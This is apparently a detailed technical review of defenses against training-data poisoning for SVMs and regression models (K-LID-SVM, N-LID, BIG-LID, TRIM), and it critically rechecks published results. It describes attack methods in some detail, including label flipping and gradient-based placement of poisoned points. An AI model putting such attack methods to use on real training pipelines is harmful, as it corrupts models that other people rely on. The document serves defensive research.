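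The experiments compared K-LID-SVM with an undefended SVM and two older methods for noisy labels. The least-squares SVM (LS-SVM) of Suykens and Vandewalle penalizes squared deviations from the target, so every training point gets a nonzero α and no small group can dominate. The label-noise-robust SVM (LN-SVM) of Biggio and colleagues assumes that each label is flipped independently with probability μ. It replaces the products of labels in the training problem with their expected values, which multiplies the terms linking different points by (1 − 2μ)², or 0.49 at the μ = 0.15 used here. Each point's own term stays the same, and more points become support vectors. For feature poisoning, Curie replaced LN-SVM in the comparison. Curie clusters the data, adds each point's label as an extra coordinate, and removes points that lie far from the rest of their cluster.

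Averaged over the six data sets, the test errors in percent were:

| Attack | No defense | K-LID-SVM | LS-SVM | LN-SVM | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.8 | 18.6 | 22.1 | 25.3 | – |
| Nearest | 20.3 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 28.9 | – |
| Farfirst | 31.3 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 33.7 | – |
| Alfa | 31.4 | 27.2 | 27.7 | 32.6 | – |
| Alfa-tilt | 33.5 | 28.2 | 28.6 | 36.6 | – |
| PA | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18.5 | – | 19.9 |
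| RA | 18.6 | 16.2 | 16.3 | – | 17.2 |
| CG | 18.2 | 15.9 | 16.9 | – | 17.4 |

K-LID-SVM had a lower error than the undefended SVM in all 30 combinations of flip attack and data set, and the lowest error of the four methods in 21 of them. That consistency is the best evidence for the defense; the size of the improvement is less impressive. According to the abstract, the defense reduces error rates by "10% on average", while the paper's list of contributions gives the figure as up to 10 percent on average. Across the 30 combinations, the mean error falls from 27.4 to 23.7 percent, a drop of 3.8 points, and only MNIST under alfa-tilt reaches a drop of 10 points. The abstract's figure fits better if it refers to a relative reduction, since 3.8 points is about 14 percent of 27.4.

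MNIST also has a large effect on the comparison with LS-SVM. Under alfa-tilt, the strongest attack, the errors were:

| Data set | C | No defense | K-LID-SVM | LS-SVM | LN-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.47 | 17.13 | 6.64 | 16.76 | 17.00 |
| Acoustic | 1,024 | 43.87 | 40.72 | 43.78 | 43.03 |
| Ijcnn1 | 64 | 32.60 | 27.05 | 26.00 | 36.47 |
| Seismic | 1,024 | 33.93 | 30.26 | 31.90 | 46.21 |
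| Splice | 1,024 | 30.47 | 26.64 | 30.58 | 43.28 |
| OMNeT | 0.40 | 42.79 | 37.68 | 22.81 | 33.41 |

Over all five flip attacks, K-LID-SVM has an average error of 23.7 percent, compared with 25.4 for LS-SVM. It beats LS-SVM by 10 points on MNIST and loses to it by 15 on OMNeT. LS-SVM performed strangely badly on MNIST, where its average error under random flips was 12.83 percent, compared with 0.64 for the undefended SVM. On the other five data sets, LS-SVM, a method from 1999 that needs no examples of attacked points, has the same average error as K-LID-SVM, 27.6 percent, though K-LID-SVM won on more of them.

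Some of the baseline figures also look doubtful. LS-SVM's average error on MNIST is 16.76 percent under both alfa and alfa-tilt, and LN-SVM's averages are also the same under both attacks, at 17.00 percent on MNIST and 33.41 percent on OMNeT. Two different attacks are unlikely to produce the same averages to two decimals, and the undefended SVM's errors do differ between them. Weerasinghe's thesis contains the same repeated numbers. A copying error could matter, because K-LID-SVM would lose its lead in the alfa-tilt averages if LS-SVM's error on MNIST were 13.9 percent instead of 16.76. LS-SVM's advantage on OMNeT under alfa is also inconsistent, at 1 point in the text and 6.4 points in the table.

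The tables give no measure of spread. For a single test set of 500 examples, an error rate of 30 percent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Averaging over five data splits and several flip rates reduces the standard error, but by an unknown amount because the runs share data. Differences of half a percentage point, such as those between K-LID-SVM and LS-SVM under alfa and alfa-tilt, should count as ties.

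The choice of C may explain part of the pattern. Under alfa-tilt, the improvement over no defense was 3 to 4 points on the three data sets with C = 1,024, and 5 to 10 points on the other three. With C that large, a training point at the minimum weight of 0.1 can still have an α of up to 102, so it may keep enough influence to distort the boundary. Lowering C for every training point would also limit the effect of flipped labels. Weerasinghe and colleagues did not include an SVM with a reduced C as a baseline, so their results do not separate the benefit of identifying suspicious points from the benefit of weaker fitting in general.

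### Results against poisoned features

Feature poisoning did less damage than label flipping, and the defense helped less against it. Averaged over the three attacks and six data sets, the error was 19.0 percent without a defense, 17.0 with K-LID-SVM, 17.2 with LS-SVM and 18.2 with Curie. The biggest improvement came on Seismic under RA, where K-LID-SVM cut the error from 24.77 to 18.24 percent. On OMNeT, K-LID-SVM's error was about 0.7 percentage points higher than with no defense under both RA and CG.

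These attacks were an easy test, since the undefended SVM's average error on MNIST stayed below 1 percent under all three. But Ramirez and colleagues report that in the original work on PA, a single poisoned point raised the error on MNIST digits to between 15 and 20 percent. Weerasinghe and colleagues point out that PA and CG choose their poisoned points one at a time rather than jointly, and that PA can get stuck at a position that is only locally the most harmful. The tests therefore support K-LID-SVM as a defense against label flips more than against poisoned features in general.

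### The defender needs examples of the attack

Obtaining the two densities is the weakest part of the method in practice. The published algorithm computes K-LID separately for the flipped and unflipped points in the contaminated training set, but a defender who could tell these apart would remove the flipped ones. Weerasinghe and colleagues describe this as a gray-box setup to show that K-LID can distinguish the two groups. For real use, they suggest that the defender could simulate an attack on their own data, assume the densities from experience with the application, or have an expert sort a subset of the points.

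The information that leaks into the experiments this way sets only γ and the position and steepness of one curve per class. No point gets a low weight merely because it is known to be flipped. But the curve is fitted to the same attack, at the same strength, that the defense is then tested against. According to the paper, the learner needs to know only the densities, not which attack is under way, but the densities can differ between attacks. Farfirst flips points deep inside a class, where cross-class K-LID should be high, while nearest flips points at the edge, where it should be closer to normal. None of the reported experiments fits the curve to one attack and tests it against another, which is the situation a defender who relied on simulation would face.

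### Why the method weakens at 30 percent

Weerasinghe and colleagues found that the densities of flipped and unflipped points overlap heavily at high flip rates. The likelihood ratio then does little to distinguish the two groups, and most points get the same low weight. Giving every point a weight of 0.1 is equivalent to training an undefended SVM with C divided by ten.

They suspect that the flipped points begin to mask one another. K-LID is estimated within random batches of 100 points. If the classes are equally large and the attacker flips labels in both directions, a flip rate of 5 percent puts two or three flipped points under each label in a batch, and a rate of 30 percent puts about 15. A flipped point's ten nearest same-label neighbors could then all be other flipped points from its true class, and its in-class LID would look normal.

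Weerasinghe's thesis plots the densities at two flip rates. They are fairly distinct at 17 percent and overlap heavily at 30 percent. But according to the text, the first plot uses MNIST and the second uses Splice, so the difference may be due to the data as well as the flip rate. Neither the thesis nor the paper varies the batch size to test the explanation.

### A network of radio listeners

The paper's title refers to its case study, in which radio receivers spread over an area try to identify malicious transmitters among civilian ones. Because the messages are encrypted, the receivers classify each transmitter by 39 features such as message length, the time between messages and bandwidth. The data came from a simulation with five receivers per region.

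The receivers could send all their data to a central computer, or each could train on its own share and exchange only support vectors. Under alfa attacks, exchanging only support vectors transferred 44 percent less data but was on average 3.07 percent less accurate. Part of the lost accuracy comes from a simplification that lets the training problem be split up. Weerasinghe and colleagues attribute another part to the LID estimates, which become unstable with few points. Dividing 364 training points among five receivers leaves each with about 73, fewer than the 100 that the method normally puts in one batch.

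### A test by other researchers

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) includes K-LID-SVM among the baselines for its defense, FLORAL, which trains an SVM against a simulated attacker. In each round, the attacker flips the labels of a random subset of the points with the highest α, and the SVM adjusts to the altered labels.

One of their data sets, Moon, consists of two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, with 500 points for training. Their attack on it resembles farfirst, since it flips the points farthest from the boundary of a linear classifier. The final test accuracies, in percent, were:

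| Labels flipped | No defense | K-LID-SVM | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.8 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| 5% | 95.7 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| 10% | 90.0 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| 15% | 82.3 | 82.6 | 91.7 |
| 20% | 77.1 | 75.5 | 86.5 |
| 25% | 71.7 | 69.0 | 76.8 |

K-LID-SVM gained less than a point at the lower rates and did worse than the undefended SVM at the two highest. With two other settings of C and γ, it also finished within about a point of the undefended SVM at every flip rate. The second data set, IMDB, contains film reviews labeled positive or negative. Bal and colleagues used a language model to convert each review into 768 features. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, accuracy was 85.8 percent without a defense, 85.9 with K-LID-SVM and 86.4 with FLORAL. The undefended SVM had lost only about 5 points from its clean accuracy of 91.1 percent, so there was little accuracy for a defense to recover.

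These results are a reason for caution about K-LID-SVM, but they do not refute it. Bal and colleagues trained the competing SVMs with their own optimization procedure. They adjusted the noise and confidence settings of three other defenses to the true flip rate, but they list no settings for K-LID-SVM, such as the number of neighbors or the source of the example densities. (One of those three, labeled "LS-SVM" in their tables, is a nearest-neighbor relabeling method, not the least-squares SVM.) If the densities came from a poor guess, most points would have received similar weights, and K-LID-SVM would have behaved much like an undefended SVM, which is how it behaved in their tests. The original K-LID-SVM experiments avoided this problem by taking the densities from the attack itself.

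## 2020–2021: regression under poisoning

K-LID-SVM needs two classes to compare, but regression models predict a number, such as a house price or a drug dose, and have no classes. The same group at the University of Melbourne developed two defenses for regression. N-LID (2020) compares the local dimension around a point with that around its neighbors, and its main tests used linear models. BIG-LID (2021), which is for nonlinear models, finds the training points that most influence the model's errors and looks for unusual local dimension among them.

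### How an attacker bends a regression line

An attacker can move a regression response to any value in a range, whereas a flipped label in a two-class problem can take only one other value. The attack used to test N-LID comes from *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018). Earlier attacks of this kind set the label at the start and then moved only the features. Their attack scales all features and responses to lie between 0 and 1, and moves both together.

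How much a poisoned point changes a regression line depends on both its x value and its response. Suppose nine clean points lie at x = 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9, with y = 0.5x, and the model is a line through the origin. Least squares gives the line a slope of Σxy/Σx², which is 0.5. Adding one poisoned point at x = 1 with a response of 0 lowers the slope to 0.37. If that point is at x = 0.2 instead, the slope falls only to 0.49. Jagielski and colleagues likewise observed that the most effective poisoned points lie near the corners of the permitted range.

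With hundreds of features, the attacker needs a formula for how the trained model changes when a poisoned point z = (x, y) moves. Let L be the training loss and θ the model's parameters. Training stops where the gradient of L with respect to θ is zero. If z moves slightly, θ must shift so that the gradient stays at zero, which gives

dθ/dz = −(∂²L/∂θ²)^(−1) · ∂²L/∂θ∂z

Multiplying this by the rate at which the model's error on clean data changes with θ gives the direction in which to move the point. The attacker takes a step in that direction, moves any value outside the permitted range back to its edge, retrains the model, and repeats the process until the error stops rising.

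The attack starts from randomly chosen training points with altered responses. Inverse flipping replaces y with 1 − y, and boundary flipping, the more damaging of the two, rounds 1 − y to 0 or 1. A house with a scaled price of 0.3 would start at 0.7 under inverse flipping and at 1 under boundary flipping.

Jagielski and colleagues attacked a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and changed the doses of three-quarters of the patients by an average of 93 percent. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) introduced a much cruder attack, Flip, in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*. Flip needs only a separate sample of similar data. It picks points whose responses lie near one end of the range, keeps their features, and moves their responses to the other end. The warfarin data came from 59 contributors, who supplied 1.7 percent each on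 average. Adding 2 percent of Flip poison, slightly more than one average contribution, raised the mean absolute error of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) from 8.49 to 10.99. About 22 percent fewer patients would have received a dose within a fifth of the correct one.

### Huber, RANSAC and TRIM

The established defenses for regression rely on a point's residual, the gap between the recorded response and the model's prediction. Huber regression penalizes small residuals by half their square, but the penalty for large ones grows only linearly. If the changeover is at 1, a residual of 10 gets a penalty of 9.5 instead of 50. RANSAC repeatedly fits a model to a random sample of the data, counts the points within a set distance of its predictions, and keeps the model with the highest count.

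Both methods were meant for accidental outliers, not for an attacker whose points have unremarkable residuals but all pull the model in the same direction. Jagielski and colleagues designed a third method, TRIM, to resist such an attacker. TRIM assumes the defender knows n, the number of clean points. It fits a model to n randomly chosen training points, selects the n points with the smallest residuals from the whole training set, fits a new model to those, and repeats until the loss stops changing. With 840 clean points and 210 poisoned ones, the random starting set would contain about 168 poisoned points, and each round should replace some of them with clean ones.

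Suppose a training set has n clean points and αn poisoned ones. TRIM guarantees that its best possible solution has a mean squared error, on some group of at least (1 − α)n clean points, of at most 1/(1 − α) times the loss of a model trained on clean data. At a poisoning rate of 20 percent, α is 0.25, so the bound covers only three-quarters of the clean points and allows an error up to a third higher than that loss. The algorithm may also stop at a local optimum, to which the guarantee does not apply.

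The defender is unlikely to know n. Müller and colleagues poisoned 4 percent of three data sets and ran TRIM with different guesses of the poisoning rate. TRIM left poison in the data when the guess was too low and deleted clean points when it was too high, and both raised the error. Their variant, iTrim, tries increasing rates and stops once removing more points barely reduces the training loss. On the warfarin data, it brought the median error back to its level without poisoning.

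### Comparing a point's dimension with that of its neighbors

Weerasinghe and colleagues wanted a defense that doesn't need the number of poisoned points. They define

N-LID(x) = [(1/k) Σ LID(x_i)] / LID(x)

where x_1 to x_k are the k nearest neighbors of x. The ratio is close to 1 where local dimension is much the same throughout a neighborhood. They modeled it on the local outlier factor, which compares densities in the same way. Comparing a point with its surroundings makes sense because clean data can have a different dimension in different regions, so no single LID value is normal everywhere.

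Weerasinghe's thesis plots one poisoned point from House, a data set of house sales. The point's estimated LID is 5.22, and its ten nearest neighbors average 15.07, so its N-LID is 15.07/5.22, or 2.89. Poisoned points in this data set tended to have higher N-LIDs than clean ones, though the two distributions overlapped. A high N-LID means a point has a lower LID than its neighbors, which is the opposite of the sign BIG-LID uses.

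Three of the ten neighbors in the plot also have LID estimates near 5. Without them, the average would be 19.3 and the N-LID 3.7. If several poisoned points with low LID are close together, they will lower one another's ratios in this way, much as flipped points can mask one another in K-LID-SVM.

The formula uses only the features, although the published algorithm also takes the responses as input. If N-LID ignores the response, it cannot detect poison like Flip's, which leaves the features unchanged. Including the response as a coordinate would help only a little on House, where it would be one of 275 coordinates.

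### From N-LID to a weight

The informed version of the defense sets its weights much as K-LID-SVM does, from a smooth curve fitted to likelihood ratios, with N-LID in place of K-LID:

β = 0.5·(1 − tanh(a·N-LID − b))

With a = 2 and b = 4, for example, a point with an N-LID of 1 gets a weight of 0.98, and the poisoned house sale gets 0.03. Unlike in K-LID-SVM, the weight can fall almost to zero. The defender again needs examples of poisoned points.

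Weerasinghe and colleagues therefore added an uninformed version that assumes only that higher N-LID values are more suspicious. It rescales N-LID to v, which is 0 for the smallest value in the training set and 1 for the largest, and turns v into a weight with one of three functions:

| v | Concave: 1 − v² | Linear: 1 − v | Convex: 1 − √(2v − v²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
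| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both the paper and the thesis give the linear weight as 1/v, which must be a mistake for 1 − v. They describe a straight line from a weight of 1 at the smallest N-LID to 0 at the largest, but 1/v is never below 1 for v between 0 and 1, and it is infinite at v = 0.

The three functions differ in how much they reduce the influence of clean data to protect against poisoned data. Suppose N-LID runs from 0.4 to 5. An ordinary point with an N-LID of 1 gets a weight of 0.98 from the concave function and 0.51 from the convex one. The poisoned house sale gets 0.71 and 0.11, respectively. The convex function removes about half of the ordinary point's influence, but gives it more than four times the poisoned point's weight, compared with 1.4 times under the concave function.

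Because v depends on the largest N-LID in the set, a single extreme point can change every weight. If the maximum were 20 instead of 5, the convex function would give the poisoned house sale a weight of 0.51.

In the tests, the convex function had the lowest error of the three, by 58 percent on House and 9 percent on Loan. Weerasinghe and colleagues explain that linear data contain many redundant points, so a learner can do without some clean ones. They chose the convex function for their main comparison after seeing these results on the same data and attacks. The tests therefore influenced the design of the uninformed version, even though it needs no examples of poison.

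### Results on five data sets

The experiments used House, Loan (interest rates on personal loans), OMNeT (the simulated radio network again), Grid (the stability of a simulated electrical grid) and Machine (the performance of computer hardware). Machine had 125 training points, OMNeT 502 and the others 840 each. The attacker was white-box and controlled up to 20 percent of the training set. The table gives the percentage change in average mean squared error compared with undefended ridge regression, so negative numbers are improvements:

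| Data set (features) | Starting flip | N-LID, informed | N-LID, convex | TRIM | RANSAC | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House (274) | Boundary | −87.3 | −66.8 | −38.1 | +53.3 | +99.8 |
| | Inverse | −84.2 | −67.7 | −70.4 | +61.8 | +47.0 |
| Loan (88) | Boundary | −7.5 | −12.2 | −1.6 | +33.4 | +22.2 |
| | Inverse | −4.8 | −8.6 | −0.7 | +22.6 | +23.9 |
| OMNeT (111) | Boundary | −20.5 | +0.3 | +31.8 | +20.4 | +28.6 |
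| | Inverse | −29.4 | −3.5 | +6.8 | +61.6 | +7.2 |
| Grid (12) | Boundary | −4.3 | −2.8 | −6.7 | −5.9 | −7.2 |
| | Inverse | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −2.1 |
| Machine (6) | Boundary | −80.6 | −76.1 | −86.2 | −70.2 | −35.6 |
| | Inverse | −71.6 | −76.6 | −62.0 | −83.4 | −39.6 |

The informed version reduced the error in all ten tests and was the best method in four. Its gains were largest on House, where it cut the undefended error by 87 percent under boundary flipping. The convex version cut it by 67 percent, which left about two and a half times as much error as the informed version, although Weerasinghe and colleagues describe it as close behind.

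On OMNeT, the convex version did not reduce the error under boundary flipping, while the informed version cut it by a fifth. The difference shows how much the informed version can depend on its examples of poisoned data. A defender without such examples could still use the convex version, which beat TRIM in six of the ten tests.

Weerasinghe and colleagues also claim that the N-LID defenses outperformed all the others in every test on House, Loan and OMNeT. This is true of the informed version, but on House under inverse flipping, the convex version cut the error by 67.7 percent, less than TRIM's 70.4 percent.

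OMNeT was also the practical case study. The model assigns each radio transmitter a risk score between 0 and 1, using 111 features recorded by the three nearest receivers. At a poisoning rate of 20 percent, the attack changed the scores of nearly half the transmitters by at least 10 percent. With the informed defense, no transmitter's score rose by more than 10 percent. However, an attacker would want a rogue transmitter's score to fall, and the paper does not report how many scores fell. It also does not give the corresponding result for the convex version.

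Without poison, all the defended models performed about as well as the undefended one. Weerasinghe and colleagues again credit the redundancy of linear data.

### Does the number of features explain the gains?

Weerasinghe and colleagues report that N-LID helped less on the two data sets with few features, Grid and Machine. They argue that LID can vary only within a narrow range when there are few features, so the values for clean and poisoned points overlap. Their plots support this for Grid, where the two distributions overlap heavily. The distributions are easier to tell apart on House.

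The explanation does not fit the Machine dataset, which has only six features, the fewest of all. Both versions of N-LID still cut the error on it by more than 70 percent, and the convex version did better on Machine than on House.

The amount of damage the attack did explains the pattern better. According to the paper, boundary flipping raised the undefended error by "25.6%" on House, 20.75 percent on Machine, 0.50 percent on Loan and 0.46 percent on Grid. These numbers cannot be percentages. If the error on House had risen by only 25.6 percent, removing all of the damage would have cut it by about 20 percent, and a cut of 87 percent would have been impossible. The numbers make more sense as multiples, meaning the attack added 25.6 times the original error on House and about half of the original error on Loan and Grid. On that reading, the defenses helped most where the attack did the most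 harm, regardless of the number of features.

The number of features may matter more for Huber and RANSAC. Both did worse than no defense on House, Loan and OMNeT, but better on Grid and Machine. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that noise spread over many dimensions hides the poisoned points.

Whether Huber regression fails also depends on the attack. Müller and colleagues tested Flip on 26 data sets, including House and Loan. At 4 percent poison, the mean squared error of most models doubled, but Huber regression was much less affected. On the warfarin data, its mean absolute error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. Flip produces extreme responses with large residuals, which Huber regression handles well, whereas the gradient attack can settle on points that distort the model without standing out.

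### The row-order flaw in earlier tests of TRIM

Jagielski and colleagues had reported far better results for TRIM. In their experiments, its error was within 1 percent of a clean model's and lower than Huber's by a factor of 1,295. In the later tests, its average error on House under boundary flipping was about a third of Huber's, and on OMNeT it did worse than no defense.

Weerasinghe and colleagues found a likely reason in the original code. The experiments appended the poisoned rows to the clean ones in each training set. TRIM should start from n random rows, but the code took the first n, which were exactly the clean ones. TRIM's first model was therefore fitted to the clean data alone. The poisoned points would tend to have large residuals under that model, so TRIM could easily exclude them. Weerasinghe and colleagues removed this advantage by shuffling the rows before running TRIM.

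Müller and colleagues also shuffled their training sets but still found TRIM effective against Flip, even when it was set to a higher poisoning rate than the true one. However, Flip's poison points have large residuals, which makes them easy to detect by sorting points by residual, as TRIM does. On the warfarin data, the training loss fell by several orders of magnitude once TRIM had removed all the poison. The two sets of results are compatible if TRIM needs a good starting point only when the poison is less conspicuous.

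### Neural networks and running time

A defender can use N-LID weights with any model that minimizes a sum of losses over training points. To test this, Weerasinghe and colleagues trained neural networks on data poisoned to attack ridge regression. Without a defense, the networks had 6 to 25 percent more error than undefended ridge regression on four of the data sets and 47 percent less on the Machine data set. With the informed weights, a network's error stayed nearly constant as the poisoning rate rose to 20 percent.

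This shows that the weights can protect a different kind of model from the same poison, but not how well they would work against poison designed for a neural network. The test also used only the informed version, so it does not show whether the convex weights would transfer as well.

N-LID is slower than ridge regression but competitive with the other defenses. On House under boundary flipping, training with the convex version took 11 times as long as ridge regression, compared with 20 times for TRIM, 36 for RANSAC and 122 for Huber. The convex version was the fastest defense in eight of the ten tests, and Huber was faster on Grid. N-LID needs only one round of neighbor searches, while TRIM and RANSAC fit the model repeatedly. On larger training sets, those searches would have to run within random batches.

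### Nonlinear models and smaller changes

N-LID's convex weights reduce the influence of much of the clean data, which linear models can tolerate. Nonlinear models tolerate this less well, because only a few points may show how a curve bends in a given region. *Closing the BIG-LID*, a 2021 conference paper by Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues, addresses this harder case. Its defense is called BIG-LID, short for "Balanced Information Gaussian – Local Intrinsic Dimensionality".

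They first adapted the gradient attack. The model is ridge regression on transformed features φ(x), which let it fit curves, and the attacker computes the gradient through φ. The attacker may add a limited number of poisoned points. Each starts from a randomly chosen clean point, and the attacker may not move any coordinate by more than a fixed amount. This limit keeps the poisoned points close to the clean data. Larger changes would do more harm but be easier to notice.

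Even so, poisoning 10 percent of the training set raised the undefended model's mean squared error by 7.4 percent on Appliances, 28.8 percent on Heart Disease and 24.4 percent on House. These increases are far smaller than those in the linear tests, where the attacker could start by moving the response from one end of its range to the other.

Weerasinghe and colleagues also varied the strength of the ridge penalty. The attack had less effect under a large penalty, which makes the fitted function nearly linear. They conclude that nonlinear models are easier to attack, but this depends on where the attacker places the poisoned points. Müller and colleagues tested StatP, an attack from Jagielski and colleagues that puts poisoned points in the corners of the feature range. They found that it worked on linear models but hardly affected a neural network. A flexible model can fit isolated points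 in a corner without changing its predictions elsewhere.

### How BIG-LID works

BIG-LID estimates the LID of every training point, trains an ordinary model, and then repeats a cycle. Each cycle starts by measuring how sensitive the model's error on a separate validation set is to each training point. If E is this error, the influence of a training point z_i is the length of the gradient ∇_{z_i}E, which reflects how much E changes when the point moves slightly. BIG-LID then keeps the s most influential points, excluding any already flagged as suspicious.

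It then fits a mixture of two Gaussian curves to ln(LID) for those points. Such a mixture describes the data as coming from two bell-shaped groups, with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and shares π₁ and π₂. The probability that a point with ln(LID) = u belongs to group 2 is

π₂·N(u; μ₂, σ₂) / [π₁·N(u; μ₁, σ₁) + π₂·N(u; μ₂, σ₂)]

where N is the height of the bell curve at u. BIG-LID takes the group with the higher LID to be the poisoned one. Points whose probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold join a list of suspects.

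BIG-LID gives all the suspects the same low weight, retrains the model, and records its validation error. In the next cycle, it looks for further suspects. After a fixed number of cycles, it returns the model with the lowest validation error, which may be from a much earlier cycle.

Taking logarithms makes sense because the error of an LID estimate is proportional to its value, so on a logarithmic scale the error is about the same whether the LID is 3 or 30. The case for using Gaussian curves is weaker. Weerasinghe and colleagues point out that the estimator is asymptotically normal, but this applies to repeated estimates of the same LID, while the values in the mixture come from different points with different true LIDs. The best support for Gaussian curves is their plot of the influential points, in which the two groups look roughly bell-shaped.

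### Why balancing comes first

When 10 percent of a training set is poisoned, clean points outnumber poisoned ones nine to one. Weerasinghe and colleagues found the LID distribution of the whole set too lopsided to use directly. Selecting influential points first brings the numbers of clean and poisoned points closer to equal, since many poisoned points have a large effect on the error.

Suppose ln(LID) averages 1.0 for clean points and 1.8 for poisoned ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. A point at 1.5 is then 2.4 times as likely under the poisoned group's distribution as under the clean group's. If the groups are equally large, the probability that the point is poisoned is 71 percent. If only one point in ten is poisoned, the probability is 21 percent, so a 50 percent threshold would miss it.

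Imbalance also makes the curves harder to fit. The procedure fits the two curves to all the points together. If the clean values are slightly skewed, the best fit may use both curves for the clean majority instead of one for the poisoned minority. The "poisoned" group would then consist largely of clean points with high LID.

Weerasinghe and colleagues report that influence alone did not separate poisoned points from clean ones either, because some clean points naturally have a strong effect on the model. BIG-LID therefore uses influence to select points to examine, then uses LID to identify the suspicious ones among them.

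A two-part mixture will generally produce two groups whether or not any poison is present, so BIG-LID would still tend to treat some points in clean data as suspect. Choosing the model by validation error limits the harm, but the algorithm as printed compares only models trained after it has added suspects, so it cannot fall back on the original unweighted model.

### Why deleting the suspects did worse

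Weerasinghe and colleagues tried both deleting the suspected points and reducing their weights. They chose weighting because deletion raised the overall error, though they give no figures for this comparison. Deletion may have done worse because it also removed clean points. By the eightieth cycle, BIG-LID had flagged more than half of the poisoned points on all three data sets, along with a smaller percentage of the clean ones.

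In a set of 900 clean and 100 poisoned points, a defense that flags 10 percent of the clean points and 60 percent of the poisoned ones would flag 90 clean points and 60 poisoned ones. Deleting all of them would remove more good data than bad. If they were kept with a weight of 0.1, the clean ones would still help fit the curve in regions where the model has few other points.

The balance also worsens over time. BIG-LID found poisoned points fastest in the early cycles, and then the rate leveled off, while it kept adding clean points at a steady rate. Stopping early would often be better, and keeping the model with the lowest validation error is one way to do that without choosing the stopping point in advance.

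### BIG-LID against five other defenses

Weerasinghe and colleagues compared BIG-LID with TRIM, RANSAC, Huber and two newer methods, DUTI and SEVER. DUTI uses a small trusted data set to rank the training points by how likely their labels are to be wrong. In these tests, the researchers trained on the n points it ranked least suspicious. SEVER computes each training point's gradient, the direction in which that point would push the model's parameters. It then uses a singular value decomposition to find the main directions of variation among the gradients, and gives high outlier scores to points with unusual gradients.

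BIG-LID had the lowest error in most of the tests, which poisoned from 0 to 10 percent of the training data. With 6 percent of the training data poisoned, its error on House and Appliances was still less than 5 percent above that of a clean model. The House result is more impressive, because on Appliances the error of an undefended model rose by only 7.4 percent even at 10 percent poisoning.

TRIM, RANSAC and Huber did worse than no defense in most of the tests. The small changes allowed in this attack tend to leave poisoned points with ordinary residuals, so sorting by residual does little to separate them from clean points. Weerasinghe and colleagues attribute TRIM's poor performance to its removal of clean points, which agrees with their own experience of deleting suspected poisoned points.

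The comparison gives little evidence about which part of BIG-LID produces the gain, because it includes neither a version that reduces the weights of the influential points without using LID nor one that replaces LID with a simpler outlier score. The paper also gives no values for the number of influential points, the threshold or the low weight, all of which a defender would have to choose. It does include an attacker who tries to keep the poison's LID low, and this attacker raised the error by less than 1 percent.

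### What if the validation set is poisoned?

BIG-LID uses the validation set both to find the influential points and to choose the final model. *Closing the BIG-LID* does not state that this set is clean. Müller and colleagues argue that a defender with only one data set must assume any validation sample taken from it contains poison, so iTrim relies on the training loss instead.

A poisoned validation set could lead BIG-LID to choose the wrong model. Suppose an early model, trained before BIG-LID has identified much of the poison, has a mean squared error of 0.012 on clean points and 0.030 on poisoned ones. A later model, trained with a low weight on most of the poison, has errors of 0.010 and 0.060. The later model has the lower error on a clean validation set. But if a tenth of the validation points are poisoned, the early model's error is 0.9 × 0.012 + 0.1 × 0.030 = 0.0138 and the later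 model's is 0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 0.060 = 0.0150. BIG-LID would then return the early model because it fits the poison better.

Poisoned validation points would also distort the search for influential training points. Measured influence would partly reflect how much each training point affects predictions for the poisoned validation points. Clean training points that keep the model from fitting the poison could then rank as highly influential and come under suspicion.

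If the validation set in the experiments was clean, BIG-LID used information that TRIM, RANSAC and Huber do not. The closest equivalent among the competing methods is DUTI's trusted data set. A defender who can verify a few hundred points by hand may be able to get a clean validation set, but needing one weakens the paper's claim that the method makes no assumptions about the data or the attack.

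N-LID has a milder form of the same problem. Weerasinghe and colleagues assume the learner has no access to clean data, yet they chose each method's settings by cross-validation on a clean data set. The uninformed version needs no examples of poison, but the reported results do not show how well it works when the defender chooses the number of neighbors and the ridge penalty using poisoned data.

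## 2021: why poisoning should change local dimension, and in which direction

The defenses for support vector machines and regression came before any theory of why they should work. In *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), Weerasinghe and colleagues tried to supply one. They derived lower and upper bounds on the LID of a point after an attacker has moved it, and argued that the lower bound in particular rises with the size of the move. If so, points that an attacker moves far should have higher LID than points left alone.

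### Three points and two bounds

Suppose an attacker moves a data point from a to b, and let c be a reference point elsewhere in the data. Let x be the distance from a to c, and let y be the distance from b to c. The distance from a to b is δx, where δ is the size of the move as a fraction of x.

Bounds of this kind follow from the earlier two-radius formula for dimension, with counts of points in place of volumes. If n₁ points lie within δx of b and n₂ lie within y of b, the dimension around b is

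m_b = ln(n₂/n₁) / ln(y/δx).

The triangle inequality limits y. It is at most (1 + δ)x, when the attacker moves the point directly away from c, and at least (1 − δ)x, when the move is directly toward c. Therefore

ln(n₂/n₁) / ln((1 + δ)/δ) ≤ m_b ≤ ln(n₂/n₁) / ln((1 − δ)/δ)

where the upper bound requires δ to be below one half. With four times as many points in the larger ball as in the smaller one, the bounds are:

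| Size of move, δ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| 0.4 | 1.11 | 3.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | none |
| 1 | 2.00 | none |
| 2 | 3.42 | none |

The formula makes sense only if the second ball is larger than the first, and Weerasinghe and colleagues' theorem also holds only when δx < y. They show in a plot that their lower bound rises, but do not prove it.

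A proof would need an assumption about where the data lie, because a longer move also changes the counts, which the table holds fixed. If the data evenly fill a flat sheet and the attacker slides a point along it, the number of points within δx of b grows with the square of δx, so the dimension around b stays at 2 however far the point moves. The size of a move matters only if the point leaves the surface on which the clean data lie.

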